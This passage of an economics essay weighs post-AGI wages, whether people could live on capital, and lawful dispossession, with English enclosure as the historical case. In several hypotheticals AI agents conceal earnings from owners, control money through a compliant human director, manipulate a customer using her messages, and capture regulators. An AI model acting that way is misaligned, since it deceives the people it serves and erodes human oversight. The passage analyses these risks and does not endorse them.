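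Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth in technology must slow at some point. Wages will then depend on scarce land and energy. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers died and labour became scarcer. AI workers remove this floor, since they can keep working at any price that covers their energy and hardware. Barnett's personal guess, which is not a result of the model, is that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below human subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

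*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any job with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which doesn't need to expand for the economy to grow. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

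In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. The number of people is fixed, so if AI left some bottlenecks entirely to them, that work would stay the same size while the rest kept growing, and it would limit total output. Using some computing power there too would raise output. Comparative advantage does not require AI to leave any bottleneck to people, because a very large trading partner may produce both goods and set the price at which the small one sells.

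People then earn the price of the computing power they save, as in the repair example. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than that, since customers would otherwise pay for the AI version. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not. If AI also does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages rise with technology, though labour's share still falls towards zero.

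He also argues that average wages would be no lower than before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn as much as they used to. If the AI economy had been paying them less than that, their move would raise total output, so a competitive market would already have moved them. Individual workers can still lose, and a breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation overnight.

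The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But people in a zone without AI would have to outbid data centres for farmland and electricity. Restrepo acknowledges this and adds that AI should help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he writes, the total of wages and income from land would still rise. A tenant who owns no land could still be worse off, because her wage could fall while her landlord's rent rose by more than she lost. Once land and energy are treated as scarce, the three models are closer than their conclusions suggest, and the remaining disagreement is about how scarce land and energy will become and how soon.

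In *Discussion* (2026), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, and say his predictions apply to a world with abundant computing power. Nobody can yet test any of these models directly, but they are useful for seeing which assumptions make wages collapse.

### Limits on computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known case for lasting wages in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that its supply will always be limited. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. Using the computing power for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so it goes to engineering and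 the human doctor sees the patient.

This example depends on the engineering being worth so much. Suppose that companies build far more data centres and the next best use of that computing power is worth only $850. The patient can now buy the AI appointment for $850 and be $150 better off. To compete, the human doctor must charge $50 or less. If the price of the AI appointment fell below $800, the patient would prefer it even if the doctor worked for nothing.

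Smith replies that this won't happen, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI. This is possible, but it does not follow from comparative advantage. In Restrepo's basic model, where AI also makes society endlessly richer, the value of an extra unit of computing power settles at a constant level. That level could still be high enough for people to live on, but the current pace of data-centre construction is some reason not to assume it will be.

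Smith's position also has a condition that many readers missed, and his 2026 repost of the essay puts it at the top. People keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power is such a limit because humans don't need chips, but they do need energy. If energy were the only limit on AI, companies might bid up its price until people could not afford food. Smith notes smaller-scale precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

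Smith doubts that energy will be the only obstacle. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. He also expects governments to step in before people starve, and favours laws that stop data centres from using too much land and energy. His conclusion is closer to Barnett's than the title suggests. Both think human wages depend on who gets the land and energy, but Smith trusts governments more to divide them.

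*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail for strong AI. One assumption that clearly would fail is that each side has a fixed number of workers. If repairs become expensive, a company can buy more chips to run more AI workers, whereas England could not increase the number of Portuguese workers when wine became expensive.

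### More capital for human workers

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that AI labour, like human labour, needs factories, roads and tools. More AI workers would make these more profitable, so investors would build more of them, which would make human workers more productive too. He adds that wages have risen over the long run even though the supply of labour has grown greatly, mainly because capital and technology grew faster.

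This is a good answer to the simplest version of Barnett's argument, in which AI workers multiply while the railways and factories stay the same. It is less convincing if investors can choose between tools for people and fully automated production. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, has a comment from its author that sketches a model with this choice. As robots improve, capital moves away from equipment that helps people. If capital earns a third of income in the human sector, as is usually assumed, wages fall unless the technology that helps people improves at least a third as fast as robots do. If robots got 10% better each year and tools for people 1.5%, wages would drop by almost 3% a year and halve in about 25 years. Faster improvement in tools for people would prevent this, and governments could try to encourage it, but investors looking for the highest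 return might have no reason to fund it.

### Bottlenecks and work that people want a human to do

Some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time, and the people who do them could become very well paid. Restrepo finds that workers in the last unautomated bottlenecks earn large premiums if AI is limited by a lack of better algorithms. For example, a roofer might earn a lot if AI can design buildings for almost nothing but no robot can safely climb onto the roof. That premium disappears once a robot can, because it came entirely from the lack of an alternative. Such tasks offer lasting protection only if some of them can never be automated and those provide enough work for most people.

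Restrepo also raises the possibility that much of today's work may not be automated because the computing power has better uses. Fortune (2026) overstated this as a claim that most human work won't be automated. These jobs would remain human partly because so many people would be willing to do them that pay would be low and replacing workers would save little.

Work that customers value because a human does it is more promising. Korinek and Suh call such jobs nostalgic and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines are technically able to do everything. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, also discusses a "relational sector" that might remain scarce.

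The price of machine labour does not cap wages for work that customers want a human to do. If output grew fiftyfold and people spent 5% of it on services from other people, those services would bring in 2.5 times as much as the entire economy produces today, and wages could be several times higher than they are now. This would happen only if the people or AI agents with the money wanted human company or human work. If wealth were widely shared, there would probably be many such customers. AI agents might not care whether a human did the work, and a few thousand very rich owners would have to spend a great deal on other people to keep billions of them employed.

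Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would last. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child away from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He is probably right about medicine, but the argument is weaker for a football match or a friend's wedding, where people come mostly to see particular people. The number of people who could earn a living from such things is unknown, and it would depend heavily on small differences in taste.

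### What happened to working horses

Critics of the hopeful view often mention horses, which also had a comparative advantage at something. For a long time, new technology was good for their employment. A horse could tow about fifty times as much on a canal as it could pull on a road, but cheaper transport increased cargo traffic so much that overall demand for horses held up or grew. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did by 1833. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

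The number of horses in the United States fell sharply once engines could do nearly all of their work. Early tractors were huge and could not work among growing crops, and as late as 1940 most American farms with draught animals still had no tractor. Smaller, more versatile machines then took over the remaining jobs. By 1950 the number of horses was 70% below its peak, and by 1960 it was 85% below.

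The essay uses an example to show why comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, a ton-mile being one ton carried for one mile. A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and if it ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns the farmer less than a day's upkeep for the horse, he is better off getting rid of it. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this did not change the result. Horses also took up stable space and the farmer's time, and tractors did not make these cheaper to the same degree.

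The comparison with horses shows that surviving many new machines does not guarantee surviving a general substitute. It is weaker evidence that AI will be such a substitute for people. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that the analogy depends entirely on the assumption of perfect substitution. The economist Wassily Leontief used horses to warn about human jobs in 1966 and was still warning in 1982, when American unemployment exceeded 10%, but unemployment mostly stayed far below that level in the decades that followed. AI might also lower the cost of everything people need, including housing and medical care, whereas tractors mainly made food and feed cheaper. The horse essay acknowledges that this weakens the analogy.

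Horses also had no say in what became of them, because the farmer who owned a horse took everything it earned and decided whether to breed another. People can vote for limits on data centres, retrain, and buy one another's services even when machines are cheaper. The most important difference is that horses owned nothing, so they had no claim on the pasture or the tractor when they lost their work. A person who owns land or shares may receive more from them as her wage falls, which is why Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to become much richer even if wages collapse.

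## Whether people could live on capital instead of wages

The hope that people could grow richer while wages collapse rests on the fact that income no longer paid to workers goes to the owners of machines, companies and land. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers get $60 and owners get $40. AI then takes over all the work and output grows tenfold, so wages fall to zero and owners receive $1,000. If humans own everything, they are ten times richer as a group, and all their income comes from property.

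A person who owns nothing can't live on capital. Living on capital also requires humans to keep owning it once AI systems run the economy, and they could lose it even if nobody steals anything.

### Who owns enough to live on

The translator's $500,000 in shares puts her far ahead of most people. The richest tenth of the world's population own three-quarters of its wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the *Executive Summary* (2025) of the World Inequality Lab's latest global report. A person in that poorer half owns about €6,500, according to Bloomberg's article on the same report, *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). At the translator's 4%, that yields €260 a year, or 26 days of the average income in Sub-Saharan Africa. At the top, fewer than 60,000 people own almost €1 billion each on average, and their share of world wealth has risen from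 almost 4% in 1995 to over 6%.

Living in a rich country does not guarantee that a person owns capital. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households own, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorest half hold 1%.

Whether people could live on capital also depends on what they own. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of wealth is in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary houses will gain much from automation, because houses aren't useful for robot factories. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Land without either is much cheaper, and the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The translator's flat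 might therefore lose value unless someone wants the land under it.

If people in poor countries lost their wages, they would also lose their main way of catching up. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, which Trammell and Patel attribute to better use of their labour. Once machines do the work, a country's income per person would depend mostly on how much capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* finds that the poorest half of the world raised its share of consumer spending from 7% in 2000 to 12% in 2025. That half has only 2% of the wealth, so it is clearly not living on its property.

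Everyone has one brain, so the ability to work is spread fairly evenly. Capital is much more concentrated, and the ownership of AI services is more concentrated still. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore expect inequality to rise by default. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households competing for control of AI labour, with those that are richer when the technology arrives getting more of it. The paper suggests that their advantage could be more than proportional, so that a household with ten times the wealth gets more than ten times the AI labour.

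Even with high returns, small savers would need many years to build up enough capital to live on. At 20% a year, €6,500 grows to about €250,000 in twenty years, but only if its owner spends none of it and lives on something else in the meantime. At least half of humanity would need wages, gifts or government payments for the hopeful case to apply to them.

### How the human share could fall without any theft

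A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay objected that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, would end up with the capital. The objection drew on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge assumes that humans own all the capital at first, that nobody goes to war, and that the change takes decades. Millidge gives five reasons to expect humans' share of all wealth to fall even under these favourable assumptions.

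New technology changes which assets are worth having. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories and railways then offered much higher returns, and owning land did not automatically give anyone a stake in them. AI may similarly make computing power, AI systems or assets nobody has thought of yet far more valuable than what people own now.

The obvious remedy is to own a little of everything, but an index fund does this only for large listed companies, and much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms that are not yet on the stock market. Some of these need so little outside money that they never offer investors a large stake. Trammell and Patel find that this problem is growing today, with private firms' share of American corporate capital up from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This is a good reason to expect inequality among humans but a weaker reason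 to expect AI agents to overtake them, because the agents would face the same barriers to investing, and a person with access could hire an AI adviser as good as any rival.

Some of the gains would also go to the AI agents themselves. Suppose a pension fund rents a data centre to an agent for $1 million a year and the agent earns $1.2 million with it, leaving the agent $200,000 to invest. The fund could have charged the full $1.2 million had it known what the agent would earn, but in a new industry the agent is likely to know much more about this than the landlord. Feudal landlords could set rents more easily because harvests were fairly predictable and tenants were much alike. But AI systems cannot own property today, so the $200,000 would legally belong to the company that runs the agent. An agent might still control money in practice, for example through a company whose human director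 signs whatever it proposes.

Even if only 1% of ownership passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners lose half their share after 69 rounds. Millidge guesses that newcomers capture far more than that today, probably over half of all new value, but he offers no data for this. Faster growth would also fit more rounds into each decade.

Finally, owning a company is different from running it. Managers know what happens inside the firm, while most shareholders own small stakes in many firms and have little reason to study any of them. AI managers would know even more and act faster. Humans could own all the shares and keep collecting dividends long after they had lost any real say in what the companies did.

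The last three reasons depend heavily on alignment. If AI managers worked faithfully for their owners, they would report the $1.2 million and follow shareholders' instructions, and the owners would lose little. Millidge doesn't rely on this and would rather prevent self-supporting AI populations from arising at all.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the European aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the state, but within one or two centuries they were minor players. If owning the old capital were enough to keep their position, they should have owned the factories too.

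British figures support part of this. In Thomas Piketty's long-run estimates, farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910. But landowners did well for much longer than this decline suggests. An official survey in the 1870s showed that about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of the richest Britons until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Many owned land with coal under it or towns growing on it, and some bought railway shares.

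Railways and steamships then brought cheap American grain to Europe, and English farm rents fell by roughly a quarter between the late 1870s and the mid-1890s. Inheritance taxes and two world wars further reduced landowners' wealth. So British landowners lost their relative position slowly, while most were still getting richer in absolute terms, and lost much of their wealth only when imports undercut the grain grown on their land.

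Few descendants of Europe's eighteenth-century nobles, who made up roughly 2% of the population, can live on rent from land. Families like the Grosvenors, who are still very rich, are exceptions.

Humans today are less exposed than the aristocrats in one way, because they own every kind of asset, including the data centres, whereas the aristocrats held so much of one. But the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats spent money on houses and divided their fortunes among their children, and AI agents may do neither. An aristocrat's grandson could also become a lawyer when the estate failed, but people couldn't fall back on legal work if AI had made it worthless.

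### How fast the share would fall

Humans have to spend some of their wealth to live, while AI agents could reinvest everything they earn. This difference alone would shrink the human share of wealth, even if humans lost no wealth in other ways and both earned the same return.

Let h be the human share, r the yearly return on wealth and c the fraction of their wealth that humans spend each year. Human wealth grows at r − c and AI wealth at r. The ratio of human to AI wealth therefore shrinks at the rate c, and the share changes at the rate

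−c × h × (1 − h)

Suppose humans own 90% of everything, nine times as much as the AI agents, and spend 3% of their wealth each year. The two sides own equal amounts after ln(9) / 0.03, or about 73 years. After another 73 years, humans own only 10%.

The rate of return does not affect how fast the human share falls. If the return is 20%, human wealth grows by 17% a year, and humans are about 250,000 times richer when their share reaches 50% after 73 years. An economy is unlikely to grow that fast for so long, but the example shows that humans can become much richer even as their share falls.

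The timing depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Years until humans own half |
|---|---|
| Humans start with 90% and spend 3% a year | 73 |
| The same, but humans spend only 1% | 220 |
| The same as the first row, but AI agents earn 2 percentage points more | 44 |
| Humans start with 99.9% and spend 3% | 230 |

If humans start with exactly 100%, the formula gives zero and their share never falls. AI agents need some property before the human share can fall, and Millidge's leaks would provide it. The speed of growth also matters with leaks, unlike with spending. If a quarter of the return on humans' capital goes to AI agents, and spending is ignored, humans lose half their share in about 55 years at a 5% return and about 14 years at a 20% return.

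Growiec and colleagues treat capital that AI systems own in the same way as capital that foreigners own, since a country's residents receive the income from neither. Before tax, what residents earn from capital is

(1 − z) × r × K

where K is all the capital in the country and z the fraction that foreigners or AI systems own. If z rises from 0 to 90% while the capital stock grows a hundredfold and the return stays the same, people's income from capital is still ten times what it was.

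### When a smaller share is enough to live on

The translator's living costs of $15,000 are 3% of her $500,000, the same spending rate as in the example. If her shares return 20% a year, which is a very high return by today's standards, they grow by 17% in the first year after she pays her living costs. She can live on them indefinitely as long as those costs rise by no more than 17% a year. If her costs rise by 25% a year, she runs out of money after about 20 years.

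Most costs would probably not rise like that. As with wages, the main danger is a rise in the price of land and energy. If land keeps a constant share of total wealth, its price rises in step with the combined wealth of humans and AI agents, and the amount of land that humans can afford depends only on their share of that wealth. Once that share had fallen from 90% to 1%, they could buy a ninetieth as much land as before, even if they were all billionaires. Farming now uses nearly half of the world's habitable land, so they would need far more compact ways to grow food.

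Trammell and Patel think scarcity of natural resources may be a distant problem, because the share of income that goes to natural resources is small and shows few signs of rising. But they also presume that this share would approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. People could then grow steadily richer for decades before scarcity hurt them, and by then they might own too small a share to do much about it.

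Owning scarce resources directly gives people some protection. A farmer who owns her field can eat what she grows on it, however much a data centre would pay for the land, unless a tax or a new law forces her to sell. A tenant with the same wealth in software shares has to outbid the data centre for land every year. For subsistence, keeping enough land and power stations in human hands may therefore matter more than owning half of all assets.

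Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that ends up devoting nearly all its activity to AI operations unconnected to what humans want. They would count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends.

### Whether wealth would keep concentrating among humans

Differences in spending also concentrate wealth among humans. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn equal returns, but one spends 1% of its wealth a year and the other 3%. After about 110 years, the family that spends less has 90% of their combined wealth. An AI agent that spends nothing is the extreme case of this.

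Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate in this way unless taxes or wars interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, like most economists, think he was wrong about the past. Equipment needed workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more, each extra piece earned less and the workers who used it earned more. That kept capital's share of income between about 20% and 40% in developed countries for a long time. If robots needed no workers, each additional robot would stay useful, and capital's share would rise towards 100%.

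If people lived on capital instead of wages, income would be about as unequal as wealth, or more so. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that the figure for income could reach about 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

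L Rudolf L (2024) argues that AI would entrench those who are already powerful, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*. If AI systems start the companies and give everyone equally good investment advice, poor people can no longer get rich by founding one, and all fortunes grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel expect wealth gaps to keep widening, because some people will save more than others and the rich will still have access to better investments.

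They add that investors also need to take the right amount of risk. An investment that either triples or loses 90% each year, with equal odds, gains 55% on average. But somebody who puts all their money into it is left with 30% of it after one good year and one bad year. Over a long enough time, the people who started out richest, saved the most and balanced growth against the risk of ruin would own nearly everything.

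Recent figures are consistent with this but don't settle it. Fortune (2026), citing a study by the bank UBS, reports that the combined wealth of people with $5 million to $100 million has grown by 8.7% a year after inflation since 2000, compared with 4% for millionaires with less. Part of that growth may come from new people entering the richer group, so the figures don't measure how fast individual fortunes grew.

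Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80% and stop there, without reaching 100%. If workers kept 20% of an economy fifty times the size of today's, they would together earn over 16 times what they earn now, assuming they get 60% today.

Albrecht argues that labour's share of income can reach zero only under one of two conditions. The first is that machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, so that people have no comparative advantage left. The second is that capital grows without limit, which requires it to keep earning enough, however large the stock becomes, for people to go on investing. Savers may want a return of 3% to 5% a year for waiting, and the best AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as newer models make it obsolete. New equipment would then have to earn about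 33% a year before anyone added to the stock. Faster progress in AI raises this required return by making old machines obsolete sooner.

This is a strong objection to treating a zero labour share as inevitable, but it is less reassuring for workers than it looks. A return of 33% only means that equipment pays for itself in three years, which a fully automated factory might well manage. If scarce land or energy eventually stopped capital from growing, much of the income would go to the owners of the land and energy, and workers could still be left with very little.

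Trammell asks in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) whether work that customers want a human to do could keep labour's share of income high. Once people have plenty of everything machines can make, they may prefer one more concert by human musicians to twice as many cars. Even a mild taste for human performers could then direct most spending to them, because they would stay scarce as goods became plentiful. Trammell thinks this probably won't happen. Armies, lawsuits and advertising can absorb unlimited machine output, since each side wants more than its rival has. People also have only so many hours in a day, and a human concert would have to compete with machine-made entertainment that might be far better. Even if people chose the human concerts, a few star performers might collect most of the money.

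In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L, Scott Alexander raises broader doubts about permanent inequality. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone or abolish property, which would make today's shareholdings irrelevant. Large families could split up fortunes, as they often did in the past, though he doubts this would matter much because some of the rich would have few children. He also suggests that people might hardly feel the inequality, because with 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars, most people in a galactic civilisation would never meet anyone much richer than themselves. That would be some comfort to a person with a secure income, but anyone who stayed on Earth would still need food and somewhere to live, and Alexander expects land there to soar in value.

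In another of his examples, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments briefly return a thousandfold. A person who invests half the payment has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next payment. The largest gaps might therefore be between people alive at the start, who had centuries to compound their savings, and everyone born later.

Alexander thinks the doubt most likely to come true is that governments would step in. Voters tolerate great fortunes partly because they think the economy needs entrepreneurs, and they might be less patient with immortal heirs who did nothing. High enough wealth taxes would eventually reduce any fortune to an ordinary size, as long as elections still decided what governments did. The translator would then depend on voters taxing only fortunes well above $500,000.

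## How property can be lost lawfully, and the example of English enclosure

A legislature that can tax away a billionaire's fortune can also tax away the translator's flat. This would be lawful dispossession, which differs from theft because the police enforce the loss instead of trying to reverse it. If a burglar steals her jewellery, she still legally owns it, and officers will return it if they find it. But if a county sells her flat to recover unpaid tax, the buyer becomes the legal owner, and officers will remove her if she refuses to leave. Lawful dispossession can also be expropriation, because a statute can take property without adequate payment.

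Geraldine Tyler lost her one-bedroom flat in Minneapolis because she owed about $15,000 in property tax, interest and penalties. The county sold the flat for $40,000 and kept all the money, as Minnesota law then allowed. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the county could sell the flat to recover the debt but could not keep more than she owed.

### Taking property within the rules

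One participant in an online debate about AI and property argues that economic agents much smarter than today's firms could take everything from ordinary people without breaking any rules. Firms already lobby for favourable laws, write contracts that customers don't read, and advertise in ways that exploit people's weaknesses. Some also achieve regulatory capture, where the agency supervising an industry comes to serve it. The participant expects agents with no goodwill towards humans to do all this far better than any firm does now.

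The translator might let an AI broker manage her shares for free. In signing the contract, she agrees to terms on page 60 that let the broker lend out the shares, keep the income, and choose the arbitrator for any dispute. A sales agent that has studied years of her messages then persuades her to swap the shares for a pension worth half as much. If she complains, she finds the industry has already persuaded the legislature to shorten the time limit for complaints.

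Large companies have long had much better lawyers than their customers, yet most people have kept their homes and savings. One reason is that courts and regulators sometimes undo what clever sellers have done. British banks sold millions of payment protection policies, many of them to borrowers who could never have claimed on them, and eventually had to pay back about £38 billion. It took years, but the regulators could understand the product and were independent of the banks.

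Agents far more capable than the regulators might sell products whose harm nobody recognised in time, or get the rules changed first. The translator could have her own AI adviser read the contract, which would help as long as the adviser really worked for her. The claim is plausible if the agents can outmanoeuvre courts and legislatures as well as customers. It is less plausible while people staff those institutions and have trustworthy AI systems to help them.

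### A tax that the owner cannot pay

The translator could lose her property to a tax even if she never signed a bad contract. In 1879 the American writer Henry George proposed that governments tax the rental value of land, regardless of how the owner uses it. Many economists like the idea because taxing land does not reduce the amount of land, while taxing work or building reduces how much people work or build. In the online debate, one commenter worried about AI systems adopting George's idea, because a flat could hold many computer servers.

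Suppose that the translator's share of the land under her building would rent for $6,000 a year as a site for housing. A buyer will pay roughly

price of land = (yearly rent − yearly tax) / rate of return

With no tax and a 4% return, her land is worth $150,000. A data-centre company now offers $60,000 a year for the site, which would raise the land's value to $1.5 million if there were still no tax. But suppose the legislature taxes 90% of what each piece of land could earn in its most profitable use. She owes $54,000 a year whether or not she accepts the offer, on top of her other costs of $15,000. Her shares yield only $20,000 a year, so she has to sell some every year. She runs out of shares in the ninth year, and the tax office then sells the flat.

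If she sells early, she keeps her shares but still loses her home. The buyer will have only $6,000 a year left after tax and so pays $150,000, which is what the land was worth before the boom. Any other site that data centres want comes with a similar tax bill, so she has to find a place the AI industry has no use for. At a tax rate of 100%, she would get nothing for the land.

The same commenter imagined a tax on matter. A person who weighs 70 kilograms contains about 13 kilograms of carbon, so at $1,000 per kilogram she would owe $13,000 a year, and she couldn't reduce the bill by moving. No government has proposed such a tax. A land tax is far more realistic. It could dispossess people if it were high and the revenue went to somebody else, but it need not dispossess anyone if the government pays the revenue back to residents in equal shares.

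Owners have faced a mild form of this problem before. In the 1970s, house prices in California rose quickly and so did tax bills, even for people whose incomes had not grown. In 1978, voters approved Proposition 13, which limits the yearly rise in a home's assessed value to 2% until its owner sells. American states also commonly tax farmland on its value for farming, even where a developer would pay far more for it. Such rules would protect the translator well, but they last only as long as voters or legislators want them.

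Another participant in the debate replied that owners could pay because their assets would grow with the economy. People could buy index funds or scarce commodities such as gold, and a land tax would probably rise more slowly than share prices unless land became especially scarce. This is true for someone like the translator if her shares do well. If they rose tenfold along with the rent on her site, they would yield $200,000 a year, leaving her $131,000 after the tax and her living costs.

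Her neighbour has the same flat but only $20,000 in shares. After the same tenfold rise he receives $8,000 a year, which covers less than a sixth of the tax. Many more people are in his position than in hers, since poorer Americans own hardly any shares. Gold is not a promising substitute. The economist Jeremy Siegel estimates that a dollar put into gold in 1802 had grown to less than $5 after inflation by 2012, while a dollar in American shares, with dividends reinvested, had grown to about $700,000.

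The reply also faces a political objection. Lawmakers set the tax rate, and they can raise it again or extend the tax to shares if owners turn out to be able to pay. The commenter who raised the problem accepted that owners would be fine if the political system stayed as it is, but did not expect it to. Growing wealth protects people against a tax that roughly follows the economy, but much less against lawmakers who want the land and don't mind who has to leave it.

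### How villagers used common land

English enclosure is the best-known case in which a legislature changed property rules and many poor people lost out as a result. Enclosing land meant ending shared rights over it and dividing it into compact private holdings, usually surrounded by hedges or fences. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) counts 5,383 Acts of Parliament that enclosed land. The historian Michael Turner estimated the area enclosed at about 6.8 million acres, roughly a fifth of England.

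In 1750, the land in over a third of English parishes was not yet private property in the modern sense, according to a Hoover Institution essay on the same research. A typical village of this kind had three very large, unfenced fields. Each farmer owned strips scattered across all three and had to follow the same timetable as the neighbours. After the harvest, poor families gathered the fallen grain, as Rosenman describes in *On Enclosure Acts and the Commons*, and then villagers grazed their animals on the stubble.

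Most villages also had land that nobody farmed, such as meadows, marshes and rough pasture. Villagers grazed cows there, dug clay and sand for building, cut gorse, and cut turf for fuel. To prevent overgrazing, they set a limit, called a stint, on how many animals each person could put out, and fined anyone who exceeded it.

Some of these rights were legal property attached to a particular cottage or piece of land. Many other people used the common only by custom, because their families had always done so and nobody stopped them. The distinction made little difference to a woman gathering fuel in 1750, but it became important when somebody had to decide who would receive compensation.

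### Whose consent counted

Landowners had enclosed land privately for centuries, but they could enclose a whole parish only if every owner agreed. From the eighteenth century, they could instead ask Parliament for an Act that overruled the owners who objected. Supporters hired a lawyer to draft a Bill, discussed it at a public meeting, and posted a notice on the church door for three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament the Bill and a document that listed each landowner, the value of their holding, and whether they supported the enclosure, opposed it or were indifferent.

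Parliament measured support for an enclosure Bill by how much land its supporters owned. A Bill generally needed the consent of the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value, although some parishes got their Act with less, and Parliament set no official figure until 1836, when it chose two-thirds. Suppose a village had 40 landowners and three of them owned 80% of the land by value. Those three could meet even the four-fifths threshold if the other 37 all signed against the Bill. Villagers who owned no land were not included in the document the owners signed.

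A committee of MPs, mostly from the same county or a neighbouring one, then checked whether the Bill met Parliament's rules and heard petitions against it. About a fifth of Bills failed, so opponents had a real hearing. But less than 10% of the population could vote, and about 85% of elections were uncontested. An English labourer who lost his grazing had no vote, unlike the Californian homeowners who could vote for Proposition 13. Enclosure is therefore good evidence of what a legislature may do to people without a vote, but weaker evidence of what it would do to voters.

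### What the commissioners awarded

The Bill also named the commissioners, usually three, who would divide the land. They had a surveyor map the parish, heard villagers' claims at meetings, and questioned residents about who used the common and for what. In Kingston Deverill, Wiltshire, the work lasted from June 1782 to August 1785. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a court. The commissioners then published an award that gave each successful claimant a compact plot in exchange for scattered strips and common rights.

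Large owners generally did well. In Barton-upon-Humber, Lincolnshire, three families who had pushed for enclosure owned 63% of the parish afterwards. People who held the right to collect tithes, a tax of about a tenth of the harvest, often exchanged it for land.

Small owners received land too, but they had to pay their share of the costs of lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences. Turner put the total at an average of at least £12 an acre, or £240 for a farmer with 20 acres, which was almost five times the farmer's yearly income. Those who could not borrow might have to sell. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Heldring and colleagues cite earlier research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21% in parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that were not enclosed.

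Villagers who had used the common only by custom usually received nothing. They had no legal right to claim, so they do not appear in the awards. A labourer who rented a cottage with grazing rights often received nothing either, because the compensation went to the cottage's owner.

The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery" that followed fair rules of property and law, and Karl Marx had also called it robbery. Heldring and colleagues report that most scholars now reject that description, because the commissioners were seldom corrupt and took great care to follow the law. This makes enclosure a better example of lawful dispossession, since the losses did not depend on cheating.

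The translator has a registered title, so she resembles a small freeholder more than a cottager. A clear title is not always enough, as many Native Americans found after Congress divided tribal land into individual plots. But the people today who most resemble the cottagers live on something they have always received but do not own, such as a state pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no accrued property right in their Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them by ordinary statute without compensation.

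### What families lost with the common

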